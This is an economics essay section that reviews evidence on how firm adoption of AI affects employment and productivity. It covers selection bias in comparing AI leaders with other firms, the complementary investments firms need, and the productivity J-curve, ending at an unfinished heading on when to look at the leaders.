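Timing explains only part of the conflict with the central bank's study, because the shortfall in that study had already reached 6% by about the time Humlum and Vestergaard's data end. The two teams also defined adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard were in effect comparing more AI use with less, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. That would shrink any difference. Firms that cut hiring before adopting AI, because they expected it to be useful, would shrink it too.

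Both Danish studies suggest that exposure captures a lot that happens regardless of which firms adopt AI, and this matters more for forecasting than their disagreement. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment had declined in Denmark's exposed occupations, as in the US, but that workplaces encouraging chatbots were not responsible. Bonin and colleagues found that most of the fall in exposed industries did not come from the difference between adopters and non-users.

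### Listed companies

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, studied 13,331 listed firms around the world using transcripts of earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors. They used a language model to check each call for evidence that the firm was using AI, not just talking about it. A firm counted as an adopter after two consecutive quarters with such evidence. They matched 1,296 adopters with similar firms in the same sector that had never adopted AI.

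From the quarter of ChatGPT's release onwards, employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at matched firms. Before then, the estimated difference was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. Rice and Guerrini conclude that generative AI has begun to replace labour. The evidence for a change is weaker than their conclusion implies, because the difference between 0.3 and 0.7 is well within the margin of error, and AI adopters may have been hiring slightly more slowly all along.

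Revenue per employee grew 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at their matches before ChatGPT, and 1.6 points faster afterwards. Companies may have first paid for AI projects and later benefited from them, or managers may have started talking about AI more when results were good. Rice and Guerrini warn that mentioning AI is not the same as using it, and that a company may announce AI projects and a restructuring at the same time.

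Hiring slowed mainly in companies with mid-sized assets, and large ones showed no significant change. Among listed firms, though, "mid-sized" can mean thousands of employees, so this doesn't confirm the Danish pattern. In *AI, productivity, and work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues report that American finance executives expect a different pattern, in which AI reduces staff at large firms while smaller firms often grow modestly. Overall, the executives expect a net reduction of less than 0.4% of jobs in 2026. Basing a forecast on any of these size patterns would be unwise for now.

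Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, analysed more than 12,000 European and American firms and found that AI raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment. They used adoption rates among similar American firms to avoid relying on each European firm's own choice to adopt.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs is about occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI.

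There is no evidence of widespread job losses at these firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their total employment rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The firms hired fewer young people for these jobs but did not dismiss more of them.

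The trend has been less dramatic than the headlines suggest. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues led with a 16% decline, adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. An earlier version had 13%. The new 19% figure is unadjusted, and on that measure the gap has grown by 4 points in just under a year, from 15% in July 2025.

Exposure measures what AI could do, so other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations could explain the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these differences, using firms with records going back to 2018. The table shows employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

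| Adjustment | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work adverts and degrees together | −8.0 (not significant) |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap, even though they rose sharply in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The gap kept growing after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. The slump in technology hiring does not fully explain the gap either, because the gap remains when computer occupations or technology firms are excluded.

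Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and in a second sample of firms the remaining gap is about 6 points and not statistically significant. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. These possibilities are hard to separate in the data because degree holders make up at most 35% of workers in every occupation in the least exposed fifth.

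The pandemic also complicates the comparison between exposed and unexposed jobs. Exposed jobs for young people boomed in 2020, gaining 13 points relative to unexposed ones, and have since lost 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 left exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic position, so that part of the decline is harder to dismiss as a return to normal.

The gap is also much smaller in a large Census Bureau survey, at 2 points between 2022 and 2024 compared with 13 in ADP's data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Bureau weights its survey, or from young people moving to employers outside ADP's sample, which has few very small firms.

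That could reconcile the 19% gap with the growth in entry-level staff at Ramp's heavy spenders. A graduate whom a large insurer would have hired in 2021 may now work for a start-up. But at about one extra junior per firm, Ramp's 1,664 heavy spenders account for only roughly 2,000 such jobs.

Evidence on how people use AI makes AI a more plausible cause of the job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to sort occupations by how people use AI. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The fall in exposed jobs was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. Education, interest rates and remote work do not obviously predict either pattern, though the heaviest-using states may differ in other ways, such as having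 more technology companies.

### Are they canaries?

Miners used to take canaries underground because poison gas made the birds collapse before people did, so calling young workers canaries implies that what has happened to them will happen to others. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), however, call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They say they don't know whether the gap will grow or reverse, and they want to track whether it spreads.

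A canary is a good warning because gas harms birds and people in the same way, but AI may not affect young and experienced workers alike. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books and complements knowledge they gain from experience. If so, experienced workers would benefit rather than be the next to lose jobs, and their employment has grown in occupations that depend on experience. The comparison fits better if AI also becomes good at the things people learn on the job, and AI is improving quickly.

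At firms with records since 2021, employment of workers aged 26 to 30 grew 7 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the sample that goes back to 2018, the gap is 5 points and not statistically significant. The gap could mean that AI has started to affect somewhat more experienced workers. It could also come from workers who weren't hired when they were younger getting older, since someone who wasn't hired at 23 in 2023 is 26 in 2026 and still missing from the payroll. Ageing alone would move the gap up the age range by one year every year, so if the gap reaches workers in their late thirties well before the mid-2030s, AI is probably affecting experienced workers too.

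## How much of the leaders' advantage comes from who they are?

Some Danish chatbot users earned more than comparable non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. Attributing the gap to AI would be selection bias, which arises when adopters differ from non-adopters in ways that also affect the outcome. Firms that adopt AI also differ from those that don't in such ways, and even a careful study of the leaders can correct only part of the resulting error.

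Take two law firms, only one of which starts using AI. The adopter may differ from the other firm in three ways:

- **Selection on levels.** The adopter was already doing better. Before it had AI, it earned $400,000 per lawyer, against $300,000 at the other firm.
- **Selection on trends.** The adopter was already growing faster, by 8% a year against 2%.
- **Selection on gains.** The adopter has more to gain from AI. It drafts thousands of nearly identical leases, while the other firm's lawyers spend most of the day in court.

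One cause can produce all three. Energetic managers may earn more per lawyer, grow faster and also put a new tool to better use.

### What a comparison can correct

Difference-in-differences compares only changes, so it removes selection on levels, such as the adopter's $100,000 head start. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, explains that it allows for selection bias as long as the bias is the same size before and after treatment.

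Selection on trends breaks that condition and leads researchers to attribute the adopter's faster growth to AI. They can reduce this error by choosing comparison firms that were growing at a similar rate, which is why Kharazian and colleagues compared Ramp's heavy spenders with later adopters.

The reliability of such a comparison depends on why firms adopted AI when they did. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out which kinds of selection the method still works under. They describe a trade-off in which researchers who assume less about how firms chose must assume more about how outcomes would have changed over time. A firm that adopts AI because it has always had a good IT department causes little bias, but one that adopts after an unusually good year causes more, because its growth would probably have fallen back anyway and the fall would be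 wrongly attributed to AI.

Selection on gains remains a problem even if the comparison is perfect. The method estimates what AI did for the firms that adopted it, and has no data on what AI would do for the lawyers in court. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) shows formally that the usual assumption of parallel trends does not identify the average effect across everyone, even when the treatment is a yes or no. A randomised trial has the same limit if its participants volunteered.

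Selection on levels may be hiding a loss among banks. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, finds that banks using generative AI are more profitable in one statistical model, and attributes this to strong banks adopting first. In a second model, which compares changes over time, adopting AI lowers return on equity by 4.3 percentage points. The size of that loss is doubtful, since it would be more than a third of a typical bank's return, a large effect for AI projects to have. The two models also differ in more than how they handle selection, but strong banks' head start could easily make a loss look like a gain.

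### From a 12-point gap to a 3.4-point effect

Suppose that heavy adopters are 10% of firms, and that they score 12 points higher than other firms on some index of productivity. They were already 5 points ahead before they had AI. If the lead would otherwise have stayed at 5, then

12 (gap today) − 5 (gap before) = 7 (effect on adopters)

Now suppose the other 90% of firms would gain only 3 points each if they used AI in the same way. The average effect is

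0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.4

A forecaster who applied the 12 points to every firm would overstate the 3.4-point average effect more than threefold. Researchers can use records from before adoption to remove the leaders' head start, which lowers the estimate to 7 points. Getting from 7 to 3.4 also requires knowing the 3-point effect at the other firms, which can't be learned from data on the leaders.

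The average effect depends far more on the other firms' 3-point gain than on the leaders' 7-point gain. If the leaders' head start would have grown from 5 points to 8 without AI, the effect on them is 4 points instead of 7, but the average effect falls only from 3.4 to 3.1. If the other firms would gain 9 points instead of 3, the average effect is 8.8. The original estimate of 12 would be right only by coincidence, if the other firms would gain about 12.6 points.

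Comparing heavy AI users with light users, instead of with non-users, mixes the effect of heavier use with selection on gains, the tendency of firms that benefit more from AI to use it more. Suppose heavy users gained 10 points and light users gained 1, but the heavy users would have gained 4 even with light use because their work suits AI. Then heavier use accounts for 6 points of the 9-point gap, and differences between the firms account for the other 3, so it would be a mistake to assume that light users would gain 9 more points by spending more. It is easy to make this mistake with rankings such as OpenAI's frontier firms or Ramp's top third by spending.

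### The first ten energy trials

Researchers need many trials of the same thing at different organisations, including ones that joined late, to learn how large selection on gains can be. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied letters that the company Opower sent to American households on behalf of their electricity utilities. Each letter compared the household's electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and gave tips for saving energy. By February 2013, 58 utilities had run 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

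In the first ten trials, which included about 508,000 households, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. The media reported consistent savings of around 2%. In the next 101 trials, the average saving was 1.26%. Because households were randomly assigned to receive the letters, each early trial gave an accurate estimate for its own households, but the ten together overstated the later savings by about a third.

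Adjusting for the differences between early and late households did not improve the predictions. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict savings in the next 101, and one method of adjustment made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials, and the later trials had more such homes, so the method predicted savings of about 1.9%. Across the 101 later trials, predicted savings were uncorrelated with actual savings. The household data missed something about the early utilities that affected savings.

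Allcott traced part of the early adopters' advantage to which utilities and households came first. Utilities usually started with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to cut, before extending the letters to others. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up earlier, and their customers also responded more. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers responded less. Only in targeting heavy electricity users did utilities deliberately choose those with the most to gain.

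Companies probably also adopt AI first where they expect it to save the most. A bank that starts with its call centre for this reason will see its average gain fall as it extends AI to its branches, even if the software works just as well. The leaders' average gains could therefore fall before any other firm follows.

The gap can be wider when researchers start from a small demonstration. The first study to show that the idea could work covered about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and its effects were three to six times larger than even those of the first ten Opower programmes. The early laboratory-style trials of AI are more like that demonstration than like the Opower trials.

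Skill can matter as much as willingness. Allcott also describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The operation worked in the trials, and its use then nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better on drugs.

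Evidence from the leaders is still useful to forecasters. Allcott found that the trials at other sites, despite the bias, predicted a site's result better than a non-randomised comparison at the site itself. A well-measured gain at a leading firm may also be a better starting point than a weak before-and-after comparison at a typical one, provided the forecaster adjusts it downward.

### Hybrid maize in Kenya

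In the Opower trials, the organisations that joined first gained most. The pattern was more complicated among Kenyan farmers using hybrid maize, a higher-yielding seed that they must buy again every season. Field trials had shown that hybrids and fertiliser raised yields by 40% to 100%, yet many farmers did not use them, and the share that did was not rising. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2009) used records of the same households from 1996 to 2004 to estimate how much each would gain.

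The average return was about 60%, before counting the cost of getting the seed, but it ranged from roughly zero, or even below, to 150%. Suri distinguishes three groups:

| Farmers | Estimated return before the cost of access | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A fairly large group | High | Planted hybrid in every season studied |
| Marginal farmers | About zero | Switched in and out of hybrid |
| A small group | About 150% | Did not plant hybrid |

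The farmers in the last group lived far from sellers of seed and fertiliser. Once Suri allowed for the cost of getting supplies, their gain was low too, so it made sense for them not to use the seed. Farmers adopted according to what they would gain after costs, so those with the most to gain from the seed itself did not use it.

The same can happen with AI. Suppose a software company would gain 7 points from AI, and adopting it would cost the equivalent of 2 points. A medical clinic would gain 10 because its staff spend hours on paperwork, but privacy rules raise its cost to 12. Only the software company adopts. If the clinic's cost falls to 4, it adopts too, and the average gain among adopters rises from 7 to 8.5.

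Suri's estimates also varied with the statistical method. Comparing users with non-users gave a return of 50% to 100%, comparing each household with itself over time gave nearly zero, and a method based on how hard the seed was to obtain gave 150% to 200%. One explanation is that each method measures a different group of farmers. Comparing households with themselves over time can't measure the return for those that always plant hybrid, so that estimate relies on households that switched to or from hybrid, which gained nothing. Similarly, a study that follows firms over time measures effects for the firms that changed their AI use during the study.

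Kenyan farmers knew the technology much better than most firms know AI. About 90% of households had planted hybrid seed at some point, with first use 19 years earlier on average, so giving it up was an informed choice. A firm that has not adopted AI by 2026 may never have tried it properly, so its decision is weaker evidence of what it would gain. Suri also had to estimate non-adopters' returns with a model, since nobody had observed them using the seed.

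### Who adopts AI early

Early AI adopters differ from other firms in most of the ways that would produce all three kinds of selection. McElheran, Li and colleagues, in *AI adoption in America*, used a Census Bureau survey to describe American firms that used AI in 2017, when AI meant technologies such as machine vision and voice recognition. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of them, but most firms with more than 5,000 employees did. Among firms of similar size in the same industry, younger ones were more likely to use AI.

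The survey also recorded who ran each of about 75,000 start-ups. The owners of start-ups that used AI tended to be younger, better educated and more experienced. Their firms more often had venture capital, had recently changed their products or processes, and followed strategies aimed at growth. Such start-ups would probably grow quickly without AI. When McElheran and colleagues accounted for these traits, the link between AI use and revenue growth shrank but did not disappear. The remaining link could reflect an effect of AI or ambition that the survey did not measure.

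*Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) uses German data covering the years since generative AI arrived to estimate how much each characteristic changes a firm's chance of using AI when the others stay the same. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the paper's figures for size, age and graduates converted to show specific differences in each.

| Characteristic | Adopted AI (2019–2025 surveys) | Used generative AI (2025 survey) |
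|---|---|---|
| Does research and development continuously, compared with a firm that does not innovate | +15.2 | +34.5 |
| Innovates without research and development | +6.1 | +22.5 |
| Has twice as many employees | +2.1 | +5.0 |
| Has 10 points more graduates in its workforce | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| Is twice as old | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Provides IT services, compared with a metals firm | +18.6 | +38.2 |
| Provides financial or consulting services, compared with a metals firm | +23.3 | +37.6 |

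The figures in the last column are larger partly because AI use was much more common by 2025, when 35% of sampled firms used generative AI. Research activity and industry matter most in both columns, while age matters little.

Czarnitzki and colleagues also grouped AI adopters by whether they started before 2015, between 2015 and 2019, or from 2020 onwards. Firms in all three groups were larger, did more research and employed more graduates than other firms. So the late adopters in existing data still look like leaders, not like the firms that have yet to adopt. This weakens a common defence of studies such as Ramp's, which is that they use later adopters as the comparison group. That comparison helps to isolate AI's effect on firms of that type, but provides little evidence about a metals firm that does no research.

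A firm's history matters as well as its fixed traits. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tested whether firms that moved to remote work during the pandemic took up generative AI faster. Because modern firms may do both anyway, Schubert used differences in how strongly other employers in the same labour markets pushed firms to offer remote jobs. Where this pressure raised the remote share of a firm's hiring by 10 percentage points in 2021–2022, the share of its job adverts mentioning generative AI was 0.4 points higher in 2023–2024. The difference was 0.7 points when comparing occupations within the same firm. The effect is modest, though few adverts mentioned generative AI at the time.

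Schubert's explanation is that remote work forced firms to move files online, improve their security and hire technical staff and managers, which later made AI cheaper to introduce. If this is right, early adopters get more out of AI partly because of money they spent before 2022, which a study of the years since would not count as a cost of AI. Job adverts capture a firm's official use of AI but miss employees who use chatbots on their own initiative.

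Even among the largest companies, the leaders in AI adoption are mostly technology companies. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how deeply large American listed companies used AI, based on their annual reports. In 2025, 11% reached the top score. Two-thirds of these were technology companies, which make up only about 15% of the sample. A company can reach the top score because AI is central to what it sells, as at the big technology groups, and its experience is a poor guide to what happens at companies that buy AI. This weakens the case for treating large enterprises as "bellwethers for firm adoption more broadly", as Yu and colleagues describe them.

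Among the technology companies, those with deeper adoption also had higher market values relative to their assets. This may be selection on trends, since investors pay more for firms they expect to grow, but investors may also pay more because a firm talks about AI. Yu and colleagues found no link between adoption and revenue per employee.

### Why support and software are unusual

Selection also occurs across occupations. Much of the best evidence on AI comes from customer support and software development, where AI is easier to use than in most jobs.

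A support worker's chat and a developer's code begin and end on a computer, so AI can receive everything it needs and deliver a finished result. AI companies can also train models on old chats and the huge amount of code that developers have published.

Companies with high volume can spread the cost of setting up AI over more work. Suppose an assistant costs $200,000 to introduce and saves three minutes per chat, and labor costs $25 an hour. A company with a million chats a year saves 50,000 hours, worth $1.25 million. A company with 5,000 chats a year saves 250 hours, worth $6,250, which is too little to justify the cost.

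Finally, the results of customer support and coding are comparatively easy to check. A customer with an unsolved problem comes back, and a test shows whether code runs. A care worker's job has almost none of these features. Nobody records how the worker persuades a frightened patient to eat, and it may be unclear whether another approach would have worked better.

The records that make AI useful in these jobs also make its effects easy to measure. Allcott notes that, in research generally, places with data good enough for a study may differ from others in ways that change the result. The occupations that economists can study best are therefore likely to be those where AI works best, and a lack of findings about care work is not evidence that AI will affect it in the same way.

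The two occupations also make up a small share of US jobs. In May 2025, the US had 2.6 million customer service representatives (1.7% of jobs) and 1.7 million software developers (1.1%), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Together they have about as many workers as the largest single occupation, home health and personal care aides, at 4.3 million.

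Developers earn more than twice the average wage, so the two occupations receive about 3.4% of all pay. If pay reflects what each occupation contributes, national output would rise by about 0.4% if every support worker in the country became 15% more productive, as in *Generative AI at Work*, and every developer finished 12% more work, the largest gain consistent with Chen and Stratton's data. If AI did all the work in both occupations for free, the direct saving would be 3.4% of the wage bill. These estimates leave out the gains that cheaper software could bring to every other industry.

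Even "customer service representative" covers more kinds of work than researchers have studied. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, only 8% work in business support services, the industry that includes call-centre contractors. Another 15% work in retail, where some help customers in person. The 15% gain came from technical support by chat and may not apply to in-person work such as handling returns.

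Other jobs share some of the same features. Bookkeepers, claims clerks and others in office and administrative support hold 17.8 million jobs, or 11.4% of all jobs. Adding all computing and mathematical occupations brings the share to about 15%. This figure is rough because it includes mail carriers and omits lawyers and analysts, whose work is digital but harder to check. It suggests that results from customer support and software could apply to several times as many workers as hold those jobs, but not directly to most of the workforce.

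### Why later adopters might gain more

Most of the evidence so far suggests that the leaders' gains overstate what other firms will gain, but there is also a serious case that they understate it. Novices gained most from AI in customer support, as did smaller sellers among Chinese online merchants. Early adopters employ more graduates and have more experienced owners, so if AI mainly helps people who know less, later adopters could gain more than the leaders have.

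Allcott gives a general reason to expect this. Organisations willing to try new things may already have made most of the improvements that would help them, so one more adds little. A software company with good search tools and automated tests may gain less from AI than an insurer whose staff retype forms by hand.

The evidence is mixed partly because some studies compare workers and others compare firms. Czarnitzki and colleagues note in their review that experiments on individual tasks find the largest gains among less skilled workers, while studies of whole firms find them among larger firms. Both can be true because the support assistant that helped novices was trained on the best workers' chats at the same company, and a small firm with only novices has no such chats. Whether later adopters gain more depends largely on whether the AI supplies the expertise. Today's general models contain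 far more knowledge of tax or contract law than the model behind that assistant did, which favours later adopters, but they still lack knowledge of how a particular firm handles its own customers.

People who start later may also change their habits sooner. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracked how households' web searches changed after they began using AI search regularly. Conventional searches fell sooner among 642 later adopters than among 366 earlier ones. However, the difference narrowed when the comparison used a fixed group of later adopters, and a drop in searches does not show how much people benefited. The study covers households, which do not have to reorganise anything to use a new search tool.

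Allcott tested for selection on gains by checking whether the effect of the letters shrank with each later start date. The same test would be harder to interpret for AI because Opower's letter stayed nearly the same from year to year, while AI models keep improving, which could hide that later adopters have less suitable work. A clearer test would give the same tools in the same month to firms that had asked for them and to randomly chosen firms that had not. The gain among the firms that had not asked would be a direct estimate of the 3 in the worked example.

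## What else must a firm change before AI pays?

Two firms that do identical work can get different results from the same AI tool if only one has the data, software and training the tool requires and has reorganised its work to use it. Economists call spending on these things complementary investments, and a new technology yields little without them.

Take a home insurer whose claims handlers each spend about two hours on a claim. A handler reads the customer's report, finds the policy, checks what it covers, decides on a payment and writes a letter. The company buys a chatbot subscription, and within a week the handlers write their letters in half the time. But the letter took only ten of the 120 minutes, so the saving is about 4%. To have AI prepare the whole decision, the company has to change other things too:

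- **Data.** Older policies exist only as scanned images, and the same house appears under three versions of its address. Somebody has to sort this out.
- **Access rights.** The policy system opens only for named employees. Somebody has to decide what the AI may read, what it may change and who answers for its mistakes.
- **Skills.** Handlers have to learn that a quick look is enough when the AI drafts a decision on a burst pipe, but not when the claim is for a fire of unknown cause.
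- **Approvals.** A supervisor signs every payment above $500. If handlers prepare twice as many payments, the supervisors' queue grows, as the code reviewers' did, unless the company lets routine payments go out with spot checks.

Each change is worth little without the others. Cleaning up records doesn't help if the AI can't access them, and customers don't benefit from a faster decision if it then waits a week for a signature.

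### Computers and reorganised offices

The original evidence comes from office computers. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used data on individual firms and found that investing in information technology, reorganising work, and introducing new products and services were complements, so each was worth more to firms that also did the others. Firms that made these changes tended to employ more skilled workers, and computers had a greater effect on whom a firm employed if it had also reorganised work.

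AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox* summarises related work by Brynjolfsson and Hitt. Firms that combined computers with decentralised work, in which ordinary staff make more of the decisions, were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers but kept their old ways of working could end up worse off. The long-run benefits of computers were two to eight times the short-run ones.

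Selection bias could explain part of this, since good managers may both buy computers and trust their staff, while poor managers buy computers and change nothing else. But one would expect the gap between short-run and long-run benefits if reorganising takes years.

### Why productivity looks too low, then too high

Accountants count the insurer's computers as an asset but cleaning records and training staff as an expense. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how this distorts productivity figures.

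Suppose the insurer has 100 handlers, who each settle 1,000 claims a year. In years 1 and 2 it takes ten of them off claims to build the records, rules and skills the AI needs. These last four years and then need replacing. From year 3 all the handlers are back on claims, and each handler settles 1,200 a year.

| Year | Settling claims | Building | Claims settled | Measured productivity (claims per employee) | Productivity with the new assets counted |
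|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 and 2, each | 90 | 10 | 90,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 3 to 6, each | 100 | 0 | 120,000 | 1,200 | 1,150 |

In years 1 and 2, the company pays the same 100 salaries but settles 10% fewer claims, so measured productivity falls by 10%. During that time, the ten builders are creating intangible assets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that, at the margin, such assets are worth the output a firm gives up to build them, which here is the 10,000 claims a year the builders would have settled. If those assets are counted as output, productivity does not fall.

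In years 3 to 6, the accounts show the same salaries and 20% more claims than at the start. The actual productivity gain is 15%, because the company is also using up assets that it gave up 20,000 claims to build, at a rate of 5,000 claims a year. The accounts leave out these assets, so they show the full 20% as a productivity gain. Measured productivity is therefore too low while the company builds the assets and too high while it benefits from them, so its graph dips and then rises in a J shape.

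The error disappears if the company replaces the assets steadily. With five people always building and 95 settling 1,200 claims each, the company settles 114,000 a year. Each year it builds as many assets as it uses up, so both measures give 1,140 claims per person.

The general version uses total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined. Statisticians estimate its growth by subtracting the growth of measured inputs from the growth of measured output. Leaving this year's new intangible assets out of output makes productivity growth look too low. Leaving the older ones out of inputs makes it look too high. The net error is

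true growth − measured growth = m × v × (g_I − g_K)

Here m is the value of the unmeasured assets firms build for each dollar of measured investment, v is measured investment as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock.

Suppose firms build $3 of unmeasured assets for every dollar they spend on AI, and AI investment is 1% of output. If investment grows 40% a year and the stock grows 10%, measured productivity growth is too low by 3 × 0.01 × (0.40 − 0.10), or 0.9 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 2% while the stock still grows 12%, measured productivity growth is 0.3 points too high.

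Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate m from share prices. If investors pay $4 for each dollar of software on a company's books, the method treats the other $3 as intangible assets and the cost of installing them. The method's main weakness is that investors also pay for market power and for expected profits that never arrive.

In the journal version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) apply the method to computer hardware and software. They estimate that US productivity was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. A working-paper version put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. Official figures therefore still understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, decades after companies began buying computers. The paper also found a small but growing effect for AI.

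*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) cautions against assuming that gains will follow weak early performance. Productivity also dips when a firm diverts staff to installing a useless tool, so a disappointing result isn't necessarily the bottom of the J-curve.

### American factories before ChatGPT

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in two sets of Census Bureau data. One covers about 28,500 manufacturing plants, whose managers answered questions about AI in a mandatory 2021 survey. The other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth figures up to 2021. AI here means technology such as machine vision for quality control or software that forecasts sales. About 23% of the plants used such technology.

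*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that plants using more AI were 1.3% less productive than plants with similar size, industry, management, workforce and equipment. All figures here are for a one-standard-deviation increase in an index of AI use. Before any adjustment, plants using more AI produced about 10% more, but the link vanished after the researchers allowed for size and industry. Comparing each firm with its own past gives a loss of about 2% between 2012 and 2017. These losses probably don't come from weak plants turning to AI, because past productivity did not predict which plants used it.

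The study also reports a much larger loss, 44%, which deserves much less trust. It relies on an instrumental variable, something that leads some plants to use AI and should affect their productivity in no other way. Here, it is whether the manager left "lack of AI expertise" off a list of barriers to using AI. Plants whose managers left it off used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI, so the method multiplies any difference in productivity between the two groups by about twelve. A manager who had never thought about AI would also leave expertise off the list, and that manager's plant might be less productive for other reasons. McElheran and colleagues ran several checks that support the method, but they apply the 44% only to the roughly 3% of plants whose use of AI depended on expertise.

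Older firms lost most. The table shows what the study's estimates imply for firms of different ages.

| Age of firm | Effect of more AI on productivity, 2012–2017 | Effect on growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | 0 | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4% | 0 |

McElheran and colleagues interpret their results as a J-curve, with early losses followed by growth. Taken literally, though, their estimates show the losses and the growth largely at different firms. Young firms gained early and kept gaining, while the oldest lost early and had not started to recover by 2021. A typical 25-year-old firm lost 2% and then gained 0.3%. These two figures measure productivity differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the early loss remained four years later. The later figures also leave out firms that closed,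 which McElheran and colleagues acknowledge probably makes the long-run results look too good.

Management practices help explain the losses. Many American factories rely on routines in which frontline workers know production targets, review performance figures and report problems. At one car plant, workers wrote down whatever was going wrong on whiteboards. At plants more than 25 years old, using more AI led managers to drop such routines, which McElheran and colleagues estimate accounts for about half of the productivity loss at these plants. The estimate uses the same instrumental variable as the 44%, so the mechanism is more believable than the exact share.

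The insurer's productivity only appeared to fall, because its accounts left out the assets it was building. Correcting the accounts would not remove the factories' loss, because they were destroying an asset, their workers' habit of passing on what they noticed.

Losses were also smaller at firms whose strategy strongly emphasized new products and markets, at about 1% compared with about 2.4% for firms with an average emphasis. A firm that is expanding can put its new capacity to use sooner.

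### What generative AI needs

A camera system that spots faulty parts needs thousands of example pictures and a place on the production line, while anyone can open a chatbot in a browser. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) used Danish surveys from 2023 and 2024, linked to official records of each firm's workforce, to test whether these two kinds of AI suit different firms.

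Firms with more STEM graduates were more likely to use older kinds of AI, such as machine learning and machine vision, while firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. Larger firms and those with better digital infrastructure were more likely to use either kind. Among firms already using AI, size and digital maturity also predicted how many different technologies they used, but the mix of graduates mostly did not. Educated staff may be enough for a firm to start using AI, but spreading it through the firm takes good digital systems.

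All of this evidence shows which firms adopt AI, but not which firms gain from it. Chatterji and colleagues find that public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise spend more on research and on selling and administration, which economists use as a rough measure of investment in organisation, but this finding has the same limit. They expect the long-run value of AI to depend on whether scattered use by individuals becomes something the whole organisation can do. That is plausible, but they don't test it.

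There is less evidence on the gains themselves. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in education, in which people's skill at working with AI affected how much they got done. A little training and a structured way of working narrowed the differences without lowering the average. If the same is true in offices, one important complement to AI would take little to provide, but employers have to allow time for it. He et al. cite interviews with software developers describing how a company undermined the gains it wanted by demanding higher output without setting aside time to learn the tools.

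The company with the customer support assistant already had a complement other than training, its records of past chats, so the assistant may not be a counterexample even though its users needed only three hours of training.

### When to look at the leaders

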